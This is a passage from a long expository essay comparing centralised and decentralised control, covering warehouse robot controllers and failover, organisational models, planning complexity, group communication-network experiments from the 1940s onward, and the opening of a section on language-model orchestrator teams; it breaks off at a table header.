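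The 5% is an assumption, and it is hard to replace with a figure from outage records. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) collected 597 unplanned outages at 32 internet services to study why they happened despite pervasive redundancy. The paper confirms that redundancy often fails, but its data came from news stories and public post-mortems, which rarely mention faults that a spare handled without disruption.

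Takeover can also fail. If one takeover in a hundred failed, and the warehouse then had to wait for an ordinary repair, that would add about five minutes a year. Guo, McDirmid and colleagues (2016), in *Failure Recovery*, warn that recovery is often faulty itself and can spread a small failure from machine to machine until a whole cloud service is down. For example, if a robot sends a report that crashes the controller, it might resend the report when the standby takes over and crash the standby too. Guo and colleagues want engineers to design recovery so that, above all, it does no harm.

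### What the robots do in the meantime

The estimate of 876 lost robot-hours assumed that robots stop whenever the controller fails. They could instead continue with their last command or switch to their own rules.

Under VDA's specification, the controller divides each robot's route into a released part, which the robot may drive, and a planned part, which it may not drive yet. A robot that loses contact with the controller drives to the end of the released part and stops. In normal operation, the controller releases the next stretch before the robot reaches the end of the current one, so the robot doesn't have to slow down to wait.

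The length of the released part determines how long a robot can keep driving without contact from the controller. At 1.5 metres a second, a robot with 15 metres released can drive for ten seconds. It would keep moving during a Raft election, but a 30-second restart would leave it standing for about 20 seconds. Releasing 45 metres would cover the restart too, but would reserve a long stretch of aisle that other robots could have used. The controller also can't change the released part, because wireless messages may get lost, and VDA considers even cancelling an order unreliable.

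Under the same specification, all messages pass through a server called a broker. Each robot gives the broker a notice in advance, which the broker sends to the controller if the robot drops out unexpectedly. This solves part of the detection problem, but the broker needs a replica as well, because even a well-protected controller can't send messages if the broker fails.

When the controller fails, a robot in an aisle can safely stop. Stopping is less safe for a robot in front of a fire exit, and it isn't an option for a drone in flight. Continuing with the last command is reasonable only if that command has an end point, as in "drive to the crossing" but not "drive north".

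Local rules are the most ambitious fallback. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron et al., 2019) proposes them for software agents that defend the computers on military vehicles against hostile programs. Central defence is often infeasible because an enemy may jam the radio or the vehicle may have to keep radio silence. The agent therefore has to plan and act alone, though a remote controller can direct it and modify its actions when the link works. Kott and colleagues accept that an agent acting alone may disable friendly software or delete important data, and they weigh this against the damage the enemy would do if the agent did nothing. Their work is a design, and they knew of no existing agent with the abilities it requires.

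If the warehouse robots could maintain 60% of their normal output on local rules when the controller fails, the annual loss would fall from 876 robot-hours to about 350. Each robot would need enough sensing and computing to navigate on its own, which gives up some of the savings from simple robots. The local rules would also get little use before a failure, because the controller is nearly always working.

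### Malone's comparison of organisational forms

A fair comparison also has to count what central control saves. The model in Malone's *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure* (1986) does this, covering production costs (processing capacity and delay), coordination costs (links and messages) and vulnerability costs (the expected cost of failures). Malone published a version of it in 1987 as *Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets*.

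If the warehouse serves ten customers and has ten robots of each of ten kinds, Malone's product hierarchy gives each customer a separate manager and one robot of each kind. In a functional hierarchy, a head office passes each job to the manager in charge of all robots of the right kind. In a decentralised market, each customer's manager asks all the suitable robots for bids, much as in Shaw's factory. In a centralised market, a broker for each kind of robot picks the best one. Malone also defines a fully centralised hierarchy, where a single manager makes every decision, as in the warehouse with one controller.

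The model assumes that jobs arrive at random and that robots and managers fail independently, at constant rates. A manager who makes decisions for several customers' orders fails at least as often as any other manager. If a robot fails, another of the same kind takes over its job. If there isn't one, service to the customer stops. If a manager fails, service stops for every customer that manager handles. Reassigning a job costs less than stopping service to one customer, which costs less than stopping service to all.

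| Form | Links | Messages per job | Production cost | Vulnerability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product hierarchy | 100 | 2 | high | above decentralised market, otherwise undetermined |
| Fully centralised hierarchy | 100 | 2 | low | between decentralised market and functional hierarchy |
| Functional hierarchy | 110 | 4 | low | above both markets |
| Centralised market | 200 | 4 | low | between decentralised market and functional hierarchy |
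| Decentralised market | 1,000 | 22 | low | lowest |

The single controller ties with the product hierarchy for the lowest coordination cost, but avoids that hierarchy's high production cost because all customers share the robots. It is even less vulnerable than the functional hierarchy, in which a failure of the head office or any of the ten managers below it can stop everything. Malone notes that fully centralised hierarchies are nevertheless rare among human organisations, and suggests that the decisions would soon overwhelm one person. A computer can handle far more decisions, though its queue still limits how many.

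Malone also disputes the common view that separate divisions make an organisation safer by containing breakdowns. A division does contain a breakdown, but if its only forklift fails, the whole division stops, whereas a pooled fleet would send another. Which form loses more depends on how often robots fail compared with managers, and on the loss from each failure, so the model gives no general ranking.

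*Modeling the Performance of Organizational Structures*, a follow-up by Malone and Smith, applied the same comparison to both computer systems and human organisations. In a 1992 reply, *Note—Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets*, Niman objected that vulnerability should include the opportunities an organisation misses when its structure keeps it from adjusting to a changed market. This objection is closer to De Florio's complaint about turbulence and can't be answered by counting failed components.

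The most important assumption for the single controller is that a central manager fails at least as often as the others. This is reasonable for people, but a central computer can be replicated to make it fail less often. If 5% of failures are common-cause, a duplicated controller stops all 100 robots for 27 minutes a year, which loses about 45 robot-hours. A hundred separate controllers without spares lose 876 robot-hours a year, and duplicating all of them would take 100 extra machines instead of one.

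## Planning for all agents at once: complexity results and simulations

A controller with spare capacity and a standby still has to decide what all the robots should do, and the number of possible decisions grows much faster than the fleet. If each robot can wait or move one cell north, south, east or west, two robots have 5 × 5 = 25 joint moves (one move for each robot). Ten robots have 9,765,625, and 20 have about 9.5 × 10¹³. A computer that evaluated a billion joint moves a second would take a hundredth of a second to evaluate them all for ten robots, but more than a day for 20.

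A group of 100 robots has about 8 × 10⁶⁹ joint moves, far too many for any computer to list. Planning further ahead increases the number of joint plans in the same way as adding robots, so ten robots planning ten steps ahead have as many joint plans as 100 robots planning one step.

The controller doesn't need to evaluate most of these combinations separately, though. If ten robots were in separate rooms, it could find the best of five moves for each with 50 evaluations. If 100 robots interacted only in pairs, evaluating 25 combinations for each of the 50 pairs, or 1,250 in total, would be enough. The controller would have to evaluate something close to the full number of combinations only if the best move for almost every robot depended on what almost every other robot did.

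Masoud (2016), in *Decentralized, Self-organizing, Potential field-based Control for Individually-motivated, Mobile Agents*, argues that a large number of agents would overwhelm a central controller. In his example of N commuters crossing a city, the controller has to check each path against the N − 1 others, which he expects to take something like Nᴺ operations. But checking one set of paths takes only about N²/2 comparisons. The exponential growth comes from searching through alternative sets of paths, and a controller can stop that search early if it doesn't need the best set.

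### What the hardness results prove

In 1984, Hopcroft, Schwartz and Sharir studied the warehouseman's problem, which is to decide whether rectangular objects in a rectangular room can slide from one arrangement to another without overlapping. They proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem (like n² or n³). All known general methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, but nobody has proved it.

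The worst cases include rooms packed so tightly that most of the crates must be moved back and forth to get one to the door. Warehouse designers leave aisles to avoid this. For robots moving on a grid, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Late Autumn* that finding the best set of paths is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast for this problem too. However, a warehouse can run well on paths that are good but not the best possible.

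Finding the best joint plan is also hard whether one computer or many do it, because dividing the decision among 100 robots leaves just as many joint moves to choose from. Masoud's decentralised planner avoids the exponential growth in computation because it does not search for the best joint plan. Each robot heads for its target as if it were alone and changes course only when a conflict is close. The total computation grows in proportion to the number of robots, and they all reach their targets if the geometry of the workspace meets a certain condition. A central computer with the same information could run the same rule for every robot with about the same total computation.

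### Optimal decentralised control is harder still

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, compared centralised and decentralised control of systems that change partly by chance. Each action earns a reward that depends on the state of the system. The planner must find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps.

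| Who decides | Information | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | The full state | Polynomial time (P-complete) |
| One controller | Partial observations | Probably exponential time (PSPACE-complete) |
| Two or more agents | Each has only its own partial observations | More than polynomial time, probably doubly exponential (NEXP-complete) |

Doubly exponential time grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. With three or more agents, the problem is NEXP-complete even if their combined observations would reveal the full state. In that case, the difficulty arises because the agents can't pool their observations.

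A controller with full information can plan backwards from the last step. It finds the best joint action for each state at that step, uses those results to find the best joint actions for the step before, and so on. It can choose the joint action for each state and step separately.

Agents with only their own observations can't do this, because each has to act on its own history of observations. An agent that makes one yes-or-no observation per step could have any of 1,024 histories after 10 steps and more than a million after 20. Its best response to each history depends on what the other agents will do, and they act on histories it hasn't seen. The planner therefore has to choose all the agents' rules together.

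Bernstein and colleagues' proof uses a tiling puzzle. Each agent sees one of two squares picked at random from a large floor and names a type of tile for it, without knowing the other agent's square. The agents incur a penalty if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring squares. To be sure of avoiding a penalty, they have to agree beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole floor. A floor with 1,024 squares on each side needs over a million tiles, although each agent can identify its square from only 20 yes-or-no observations. A controller that could see both squares would only have to find two tiles that fit.

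However, planning for a fleet isn't easy even with full information. The comparison measures difficulty against the number of possible states, and ten robots on a floor with 691 free cells can stand in more than 10²⁸ different arrangements. The result also concerns the search for optimal rules in the worst case, so it has the same limits as the 1984 result. Decentralised robots can do useful work with simple rules that aren't optimal. The comparison also ignores the resources a real central controller needs to gather its information.

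### Planning for 10,000 robots in a second

Multi-agent path finding is the problem of finding collision-free routes for many robots. In the lifelong version, which is closer to warehouse work, robots receive a new goal whenever they reach the current one, and the measure of a planner is throughput, the number of goals the fleet reaches in a given time. According to *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings* (2024), standard tests used no more than 1,000 robots and usually allowed one to five minutes for planning. In 2023 a competition sponsored by Amazon Robotics raised the number to 10,000 and cut the planning time to one second per step.

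*Scalable Long-Horizon Planning with Staggered Updates for Lifelong MAPF* (Sanjay and Li, 2026) describes a central planner called PUSH that also coordinates up to 10,000 simulated robots with one second per step. It always keeps a collision-free path of ten steps for every robot. At each step it replans only some of the robots, in order of priority, mainly those that have followed their current path for five steps and those about to wait. A robot's new path may cross that of one lower-priority robot, which must then find a new path and may displace another robot in turn. If no arrangement works, the robots keep their old paths. PUSH can spend the rest of the second replanning robots at random and keeping any change that brings the fleet closer to its goals.

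These shortcuts are necessary even for much smaller fleets. Sanjay and Li also tested a planner that finds new paths for the whole fleet at once. With 500 robots in a small warehouse, it couldn't finish in time if it looked more than eight steps ahead. With 300 robots in a layout of long corridors, the limit was three steps. But planners that look only a few steps ahead do badly in narrow spaces. When robots had to wait 20 steps at each goal, PUSH's best throughput in a large warehouse was 25% higher than that of a leading short-range planner. A simplified PUSH that never displaced other robots did as well with small fleets, where a planner can ignore some interactions between robots, but its throughput collapsed above 3,000 robots in the same warehouse.

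A central planner can work quickly and still produce poor plans. Tang and colleagues simulated 100 robots on a floor modelled on an existing automated warehouse. Their planner was allowed one second per call but used only 4.8 milliseconds, stopping at the first workable plan. They then ran six trials in which a language-model agent rewrote the planner's code, testing up to 100 versions in each. The best versions raised throughput by 22% to 60%.

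Much of the improvement came from managing narrow corridors better. Over two-thirds of the floor's free cells were in corridors one robot wide, where a robot that stops to load or unload blocks the robots behind it. Several of the new planners gave priority to robots leaving a corridor and avoided sending others to places behind an occupied cell. Some also used far more computing, averaging 0.3 to 0.6 seconds per call. A central computer therefore had time to achieve much higher throughput than the original planner did. The new planners may still fall well short of the optimum, which the study didn't compute.

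Published totals for real fleets don't show how many robots one controller can handle. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) reports that the company has hundreds of thousands of robots, which carry out tasks issued by a centralised coordinator. But they are spread over hundreds of warehouses, and the paper gives no number for a single floor.

Simulated robots are also easier to plan for than real ones. According to *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026), path-finding models typically assume that all robots move in step, one cell at a time. Sanjay and Li report that planners that look ahead and allow for acceleration and braking have so far handled only a few hundred robots. The 10,000-robot figure is therefore evidence about central computation, and a warehouse with 10,000 real robots would be a harder test.

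*DeepFleet* may also help explain why approximations work as well as they do. Amazon's researchers trained models on warehouse data to predict robots' movements over the next minute. One model used only each robot's surroundings, including its 30 nearest neighbours, and its predicted paths were off by an average of 8.7 metres. Another processed an image of the whole floor and had nine times as many parameters, but was off by 25 metres. The models differed in other ways, including how much data they learned from, so this isn't a clean test, but the result is consistent with the idea that a robot's next moves depend mostly on a small part of the fleet.

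### A crawler with one control centre or many

Central control can also help when the agents are physically connected. Gagliardi and Seminara (2025), in *Learning to crawl*, simulated an octopus-inspired soft crawler made of a row of suckers joined by springs. A wave of contraction runs along its body automatically, and the only decision is which suckers grip the ground at each moment. The crawler can sense only whether each spring is compressed or stretched. It learned by trial and error, with forward speed as the reward.

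The researchers compared distributed and central learning. In the distributed version, each sucker learned its own rule from the springs next to it. In the central version, one control centre received the state of every spring and decided what all the suckers did. With 12 suckers, the central version was about 17% faster than the distributed version and 30% faster than a version in which all suckers followed the same rule.

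Gagliardi and Seminara then made one randomly chosen sucker at each step grip or let go at random. The centrally controlled crawler lost less than 10% of its speed, compared with about 20% for the distributed versions. A permanent fault in the head, the most important sucker, slowed fully distributed crawlers by 60%, but slowed crawlers with two control centres, each in charge of six suckers, by less than 20%. Central control limited the damage in these tests, although Masoud warns that it can allow the failure of one agent to bring down the whole group. This is probably because a control centre responds to the combined state of many springs, while an independent sucker responds only to its neighbours. The study did not test the failure of a control centre, which would affect every sucker under it.

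The table needed for central learning grew exponentially with the number of suckers. An independent sucker needs a table of eight entries, one for each combination of four spring states and two actions. A single control centre for 12 suckers needs 2¹¹ × 2¹², or about 8.4 million entries, and one for 15 suckers needs about 537 million. Training a single centre failed beyond 15 suckers. Independent suckers with their own rules also failed beyond 15, probably because each was learning while the others kept changing their behaviour. Two control centres for 12 suckers needed 2,048 entries each and were almost as fast as one.

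Most of the single centre's huge table turned out to be unnecessary. The best central policy took the crawler through only 26 of the 2,048 possible combinations of spring states, but the learning program couldn't identify those 26 in advance. Some of central control's advantage probably also came from the crawler's crude sensors, since combining many poor measurements made up for the lack of good ones. Responses in the model are instantaneous, so it doesn't show what happens when measurements take time to reach the centre.

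### Dispersed knowledge and the price of cold air

The best-known argument that a centre can't gather the information it needs comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which ships are half-empty or which machines are idle, and is scattered among people who can't pass all of it to a central planner. Prices let them coordinate anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, even if they don't know what caused the shortage.

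De Florio's objection about turbulent environments is similar, but he puts more weight on how quickly events come to depend on one another. This point also counts against local control. He warns in the same paper that specialists who concentrate on their own part of the environment can miss new connections between events.

In the mid-1990s, Huberman and Clearwater applied the dispersed-knowledge argument to air conditioning. They accepted that an all-knowing controller could run a building perfectly, but thought such knowledge was seldom available. They proposed a market in which offices traded cold air, and reported that it outperformed conventional control. *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (Ygge and Akkermans, 2011; first published in 1999) examined what the market contributed to that result.

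One simulation modelled 100 offices along a single pipe of cold air, on hot days with the sun moving round the building. The score measured how unevenly the offices missed their target temperatures. When cold air was limited, independent thermostats did badly, because offices near the start of the pipe took what they needed and left too little for those at the end. Huberman and Clearwater's market reduced the unevenness at least tenfold.

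Ygge and Akkermans then removed parts of the market to see which ones mattered. Removing the money or fixing the bid prices made no difference, but removing the auction made the score about ten times better. The market had succeeded because the offices shared their temperatures and targets before each auction. A standard controller that used the same information also scored about ten times better than the market. It adjusted each office's cold air according to how much that office's error differed from the average.

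Some of the improvement from removing the auction came from a flaw in the score, which did not include the average temperature. A building where every office was ten degrees too hot could therefore get a perfect score. Because of this, Ygge and Akkermans required their later designs to use all the available cold air.

Ygge and Akkermans also designed a better market, in which offices did not share their temperatures. Each office sends an auctioneer a list of how much more or less cold air it wants at each price. Suppose three offices would ideally change their supply by +3, +1 and −1 units, but the total supply is fixed. The auctioneer raises the price until each office asks for one unit less, which gives +2, 0 and −2. A central controller gets the same answer by subtracting the average request from each request. Ygge and Akkermans proved that the two methods are equivalent as long as the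 offices respond equally to prices and none has reached the limit of its supply.

This partly supports Hayek, since a list of bids can replace detailed local information with no loss of performance. But it does not support the idea that markets do better than a well-informed centre. Every office sends its bids to one auctioneer, which calculates one price for the whole building, although Ygge and Akkermans call their market fully decentralised. If the auctioneer is a single computer, it can become congested or fail just like a central controller.

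### When local knowledge can't reach the centre

How quickly a report must arrive depends on how long its contents stay true. If a robot travelling at 1.5 metres a second detects a person half a metre away, it has a third of a second before it hits them. It would travel 15 centimetres while waiting 100 milliseconds for a command, and if it waited a full second it would already have hit them. Robots therefore need to brake on their own. But if the controller is choosing which robot should make a one-minute trip, a position that is one second old will change the choice only when two robots are almost equally suitable.

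Masoud claims that any central solution is short-lived, because conditions change between the start of planning and the moment the agents receive their instructions. This is a serious problem for a planner that takes minutes, but much less so for one that takes 4.8 milliseconds, or for PUSH, which revises part of its plan at every step. Planning time is only part of the delay, however, because reports can also wait in a queue before the planner can use them.

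Sending reports can also take too much energy. Van der Horst and Noble, in *Distributed and Centralized Task Allocation*, simulated 225 agents, representing small satellites, in a 15-by-15 grid. Each agent could communicate only with its immediate neighbours, so messages to more distant agents had to be relayed, and every transmission used energy. In one system, a central manager regularly polled all the agents to keep its map of the network current. In the other, an agent with work to hand out auctioned it among agents within a few links.

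When no agents failed, the central manager completed every task, while auctions that reached too few agents missed some. As failures became more common, the manager's map went out of date more often, and its performance fell faster than the auctions' did. At one moderate failure rate, completing 39 of 40 tasks took about 1,500 units of energy with central control and 610 with auctions.

Van der Horst and Noble estimate that central control would be more efficient in this example only below about 16 agents, but they stress that the threshold would differ for other systems. In their formula, the communication needed for polling grows with the square of the number of agents, because a larger network has more reports to send and the reports have farther to travel. If every robot had a direct radio link to the controller, as in the warehouse, it would grow only in proportion to the number of robots.

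The estimate of 16 is also probably too low. With one poll every 50 steps, polling accounts for only about 6% of the energy the formula assigns to central control at that size. Nearly all the rest goes to transferring each task the maximum distance across the grid, which a manager with a map would usually avoid. Still, links that are unreliable or use a lot of energy weaken the case for central control. In *Self-organised communication-aware control structures for robot swarms* (2025), Kelly found that more centralisation did not guarantee better performance in a swarm with limited communication.

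Some knowledge never gets into a message. A robot doesn't need to send its camera footage if it can report that aisle 9 is blocked, but someone has to decide in advance which facts are worth reporting. A human packer might notice that a stack of boxes is about to fall and have no way to enter that into the system. Hayek's argument is strongest here, and a faster network would not help. People may also have reasons to misreport what they know, for instance if a department gets more resources by exaggerating its needs. The simulated offices never did this, because their designers had given them fixed rules for bidding.

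## Laboratory experiments with groups of people

In the late 1940s, the psychologist Alex Bavelas began to study groups in which each member had part of the information needed for a decision. He wanted to know whether some patterns of communication would give better results than others, even if all of them were logically adequate. The best-known test was a doctoral project at MIT. *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949) described it in full two years before a journal article on it appeared.

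Leavitt divided 100 undergraduates into 20 groups of five. Each group sat round a table with partitions, so that members couldn't see one another. Every member had a card showing five of six possible symbols, and only one symbol appeared on all five cards. The group had to find that symbol, and a problem ended when all five members had switched on a light to give their answer. They weren't supposed to talk, but they could pass written notes through slots in the partitions. Leavitt created four patterns by blocking some of the slots:

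- In the circle, each person could write to two neighbours.
- The chain was a circle with one link missing.
- In the Y, three people had a link to the centre, and the fifth could reach it only through one of them.
- In the wheel, four people could write only to the fifth, which made it a star network with a human controller.

Five groups worked in each pattern and solved 15 problems in about 50 minutes. Leavitt randomised the order in which he ran the patterns and changed only the links, so the comparison was causal. But with so few groups, it could reliably detect only large differences.

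In any of the patterns, five people need at least eight messages, four to bring all the information to one person and four to send out the answer, but the minimum time varies. If each person can send only one message at a time, the wheel needs five steps, one for the four reports to arrive and four for the centre to reply to each member in turn. The circle can finish in three steps if its members exchange 14 messages. By this calculation, Leavitt's circle groups should have been the fastest.

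### The wheel and the circle

The results, averaged over each pattern's groups or members, were as follows:

| | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct solution | 50 s | 53 s | 35 s | 32 s |
| Fewest messages in a correct solution | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors in all 15 problems | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors in the last eight problems | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
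| Enjoyment of own job (0–100) | 66 | 62 | 58 | 47 |

At their best, the wheel groups were much faster than the circle groups. People at the centre avoided the expected delay by writing several replies before sending any, and sometimes by passing two notes at once, one with each hand. Most wheel groups had a settled routine by the fourth or fifth problem. The circle groups never found the three-step method, and most of their members kept sending notes until they had an answer. But average speeds didn't differ clearly between the patterns, and Leavitt thought the time needed to write and pass notes would have hidden any small effect.

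Circle groups sent so many messages partly because the instructions told them to finish as quickly as possible. Leavitt mentions a separate experiment in which groups had an incentive to save messages instead, and circle and chain groups then solved the problem with the minimum number.

One of the five wheel groups made 34 of that pattern's 49 errors. Its central member mistook the other members' reports for answers and passed them on. A wrong symbol was missing from only one of the five cards, so when the centre sent out a wrong answer, at least three of the other four members could not tell that it was wrong. De Florio had this danger in mind when he wrote that the system depends on how the controller behaves as well as on whether it is working. Circle groups made more errors but corrected 61% of them, compared with 37% in the chain. Leavitt wrote that the circle had corrected the largest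 share, but his averages give 78% for the wheel.

The average enjoyment rating for the wheel hides a large difference between positions. The people at the centre rated their enjoyment at 97 out of 100, while the other four positions averaged 31. In the circle, every position averaged between 58 and 71. Boredom is not a concern with warehouse robots, but it could matter a great deal in a care service or a company.

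Some members discovered a shortcut, and its spread hints at how easily each pattern could change its methods. There were only six symbols, so a member could save time by reporting the one symbol missing from a card instead of the five on it. Someone in each of two circle groups found this shortcut, and all five members of both groups adopted it. Members of four wheel groups also found it, but only one of those groups adopted it fully, and in at least one wheel group a member who suggested it was told not to use it. Six groups are too few to prove anything, but the result fits De Florio's complaint that central control is hard to adjust.

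### Slow work or slow learning?

The wheel might have been faster because its links suited the task, or because its members had less to work out about who should do what. Guetzkow and Simon, in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (1955), tried to separate these explanations. They compared the wheel and the circle with an all-channel network, in which everyone could write to everyone else. According to Cohen (1959), in *The effects of changes in patterns of communication*, members could send only coded information about the problem while solving it, and could discuss roles only between problems.

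Groups were fastest in the wheel, slower in the all-channel network and slowest in the circle, and the slower the network, the more difficulty they had forming a stable organisation. The all-channel result is the most informative because that network contains every link in the wheel. Its members could have chosen a centre and ignored the other links, but they had to agree on this first, whereas the wheel left its members no choice. *A simulation study of one and two level hierarchical communication networks* (Shane, 1976) reports Guetzkow and Simon's conclusion that the limiting times were the same in all three networks once groups had a chance to develop the most efficient arrangement. On this view, the network affects how quickly a group learns to organise itself but has little effect on how quickly it can work once organised.

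The psychologist Marvin Shaw (not the Shaw who designed the factory bidding scheme) objected that the evidence showed only a correlation between being organised and being fast. Schein's 1958 experiments gave this objection some support. The most organised groups were also the most efficient by the end, but efficiency had developed before organisation.

A much longer experiment by Burgess in 1968 better supports Guetzkow and Simon's view. According to Shane, most earlier studies had stopped after 60 problems or fewer, when groups might still have been learning. Burgess continued his experiment until performance levelled off, which took 200 to 300 problems in the wheel and 500 to 600 in the circle. Both networks then worked at a similar rate. He also used feedback and reinforcement, so practice may not have been the only reason the circle caught up.

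If Burgess is right, Leavitt's 15 problems covered only the very beginning of learning. The wheel's advantage would then be greatest in a group that has just formed or often changes members, and would shrink in one that does the same work for years.

### Harder problems and an overloaded centre

Marvin Shaw found in 1954 that circles solved problems faster than wheels, the opposite of Leavitt's result. His groups did arithmetic, which is harder than finding a common symbol. To test whether this explained the difference, he ran 12 groups in each network, half on symbol problems and half on arithmetic. Cohen reports that the results supported Shaw's explanation. In a 1964 review, Shaw concluded that centralised networks generally did better on simple tasks and worse on complex ones.

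He attributed this to saturation, an overload of the person at the centre, who has to read every report, work out the answer and reply to everyone. Saturation is closely related to utilisation, the share of the controller's capacity in use, but it can increase even if the number of agents and messages stays the same. For example, if the person at the centre of a five-person wheel needs 2 seconds to deal with each report, four reports take 8 seconds. If each report requires 30 seconds of arithmetic, they take two minutes, while the other four people wait. In a circle, those four could do some of the arithmetic themselves.

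Leavitt's task was probably far from saturating anyone. The people at the centre of his wheel networks sent about seven messages per problem, almost four times as many as each of the others, and they were the happiest people in the experiment.

A task can also be hard because people have no agreed words for what they see. In an experiment by Smith that Cohen describes, groups of five had to find which coloured marble they all had. The first 15 sets of marbles were plain, and the next 15 were mottled and hard to describe. Wheel groups slowed down least at first, but their lead in speed soon stopped being statistically significant. They also kept making many errors, while circle groups improved until, in the last five problems, they made no more errors than they had with plain marbles.

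Christie, Luce and Macy used similar marbles and told some wheel groups about their errors after each problem. These groups slowly improved, while wheel groups without this feedback didn't. So wheel groups struggled at least partly because they lacked information about their mistakes, which a designer could supply without giving up central control.

Burt and Reagans (2022), in *Team talk*, analysed a modern version of Leavitt's experiment, in which 77 teams of five people exchanged messages by computer. The organisers randomly assigned people to positions in networks that ranged from one with a single centre to one that linked everyone. Each team had up to 15 problems, as in 1949. Instead of circles and stars, they had to identify abstract figures made from puzzle pieces. Members therefore needed to agree on names for the figures, and they sent an average of at least 65 messages per problem.

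The more a team's communication went through one person, the less likely it was to settle on shared names, and the worse it performed. This supports Shaw's conclusion about complex tasks, but not necessarily his explanation, because even a central person with plenty of time would be the only one who had read everybody's descriptions. The timing of messages predicted shared names even better than the network did, but the organisers had assigned only the networks, so a team's timing could have resulted from how well its members were doing on the task. The experiment had only 15 problems, so it also doesn't show whether centralised teams would have caught up after more practice, as Burgess's circles did.

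The network hardly matters on some tasks. Heise and Miller tested groups of three who spoke over an intercom with varying amounts of noise. When members had to combine lists of words, the differences between networks grew as the noise increased. When they had to make as many words as possible from the letters of a given word, which people could do on their own, the networks did not differ systematically.

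Sharing information widely can also reduce the variety of solutions a group finds when a problem has several good answers. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had people guess numbers and see the scores their neighbours' guesses earned. Members of a group tended to converge on similar solutions even when an equally good alternative existed. A network without a controller can thus end up with as little variety as one whose controller picks the answer for everyone.

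Shaw's division between simple and complex tasks is a useful guide to these results, but it has many exceptions. Collins and Raven, who reviewed the field in 1969, wrote that it was "almost impossible to make a simple generalization about any variable" without finding a study that contradicted it. Shane adds that neither saturation nor any other single measure had explained all of a network's effects on performance.

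### Changing a group that already works

A few experiments changed a group's structure after its members had learned to work together. Flament had groups of five choose a central person and solve problems in a highly centralised network. He then either kept that network or made it less centralised, and either kept the central person or replaced them. As Cohen recounts, groups in the less centralised networks took longer, sent more messages and made more errors. Flament attributed this partly to confusion between old and new ways of solving the problem. Moving away from central control can therefore make a group perform worse, at least at first.

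Adding one person can slow a group down even when there is no central controller. In a 2003 experiment by Weber and Camerer, which Burt and Reagans describe, one person in a pair had to tell the other which eight of 16 office photographs to pick, and in what order. Over 20 rounds, the average time fell from 249 seconds to 48, because partners invented short names for the pictures. The researchers then added a third person who had learned different names in another pair, and the next round took 3.7 times as long as the one before. The enlarged groups recovered over the next ten rounds. Groups that had three members from the start eventually became as fast as pairs, so the larger number of people didn't cause the slowdown. The delay came from teaching the newcomer the group's names for the pictures, whereas De Florio's objection was that each new agent needs a new line to the controller.

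None of these network experiments tested what happens as a group becomes large. Most groups had three to five members. *Subject Performance in Two Six-Man Communication Network Experiments*, published in *Management Science*, was perhaps the first report on groups of six in networks of Bavelas's type.

Leavitt's method of counting steps suggests that a larger wheel, with 100 people around the centre, would need 101 steps. Even if the person at the centre could read all 100 reports at once, they would still have to send 100 replies one at a time. Seven steps would be enough if all 101 people could write to one another, but a circle of 101 people would need at least 50, since some information would have to pass through 50 links. The count predicted the speed of five-person groups poorly, partly because the person at the centre could prepare replies in advance and pass two at once, but these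 shortcuts would save much less of the delay with 100 replies to write.

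## Controlled experiments with teams of language-model agents

Researchers can repeat experiments like Leavitt's hundreds of times with language models in place of students. Each agent is a language model that can use tools such as a search engine or a code editor. The orchestrator takes the place of the person at the centre of the wheel and can become saturated in much the same way.

### How an orchestrator works

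Suppose a user asks which of three companies has the healthiest finances. The orchestrator, itself a language model, writes a brief for each company. Ordinary software then starts three helpers and gives each one a brief and a set of tools. The helpers work separately and write reports, which the software adds to the orchestrator's input. The orchestrator reads the reports and either answers the user or writes more briefs. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) treats each cycle of directing, delegating and reading as one step, and equates six of these steps with 20 to 30 reasoning steps by a single agent.

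An orchestrator's context window is the amount of text it can hold at once, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). The user's request, the descriptions of the helpers, the orchestrator's own briefs and all the reports must fit in it. In the *SSR* experiment, describing 1,000 agents took 63,645 tokens, or about 64 per agent. A window of 16,384 tokens would have room for about 257 descriptions and nothing else. Sixteen reports of 1,000 tokens would nearly fill the same window, even if they arrived an hour apart. A full window stays full until the software cuts or condenses the text, whereas the warehouse controller's queue shrinks whenever reports stop arriving. Cutting or condensing the text may also remove something the orchestrator needs.

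The orchestrator also can't read a new report while it is writing a brief. In some systems, it waits for every helper to finish before it starts the next round, so each round lasts as long as the slowest helper takes. If each helper took one minute 90% of the time and ten minutes the other 10%, a round would last 3.4 minutes on average with three helpers and 8.9 minutes with 20.

### The same tasks under five structures

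Comparisons between agent teams often change the prompts, tools or computing budget along with the structure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to change only the structure and the model. In the 2026 revision of their study, they tested five structures:

- A single agent did the whole task.
- In independent teams, three agents worked separately, and software joined their answers without comparing them.
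- In centralised teams, an orchestrator directed three helpers for up to five rounds.
- In decentralised teams, three agents debated for three rounds to reach a consensus.
- Hybrid teams had an orchestrator, but the helpers could also exchange some messages.

The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Each configuration attempted 50 to 100 tasks on four of the benchmarks, but only 20 on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Averaged over the models, the success rates were as follows:

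| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Centralised team | Relative change |
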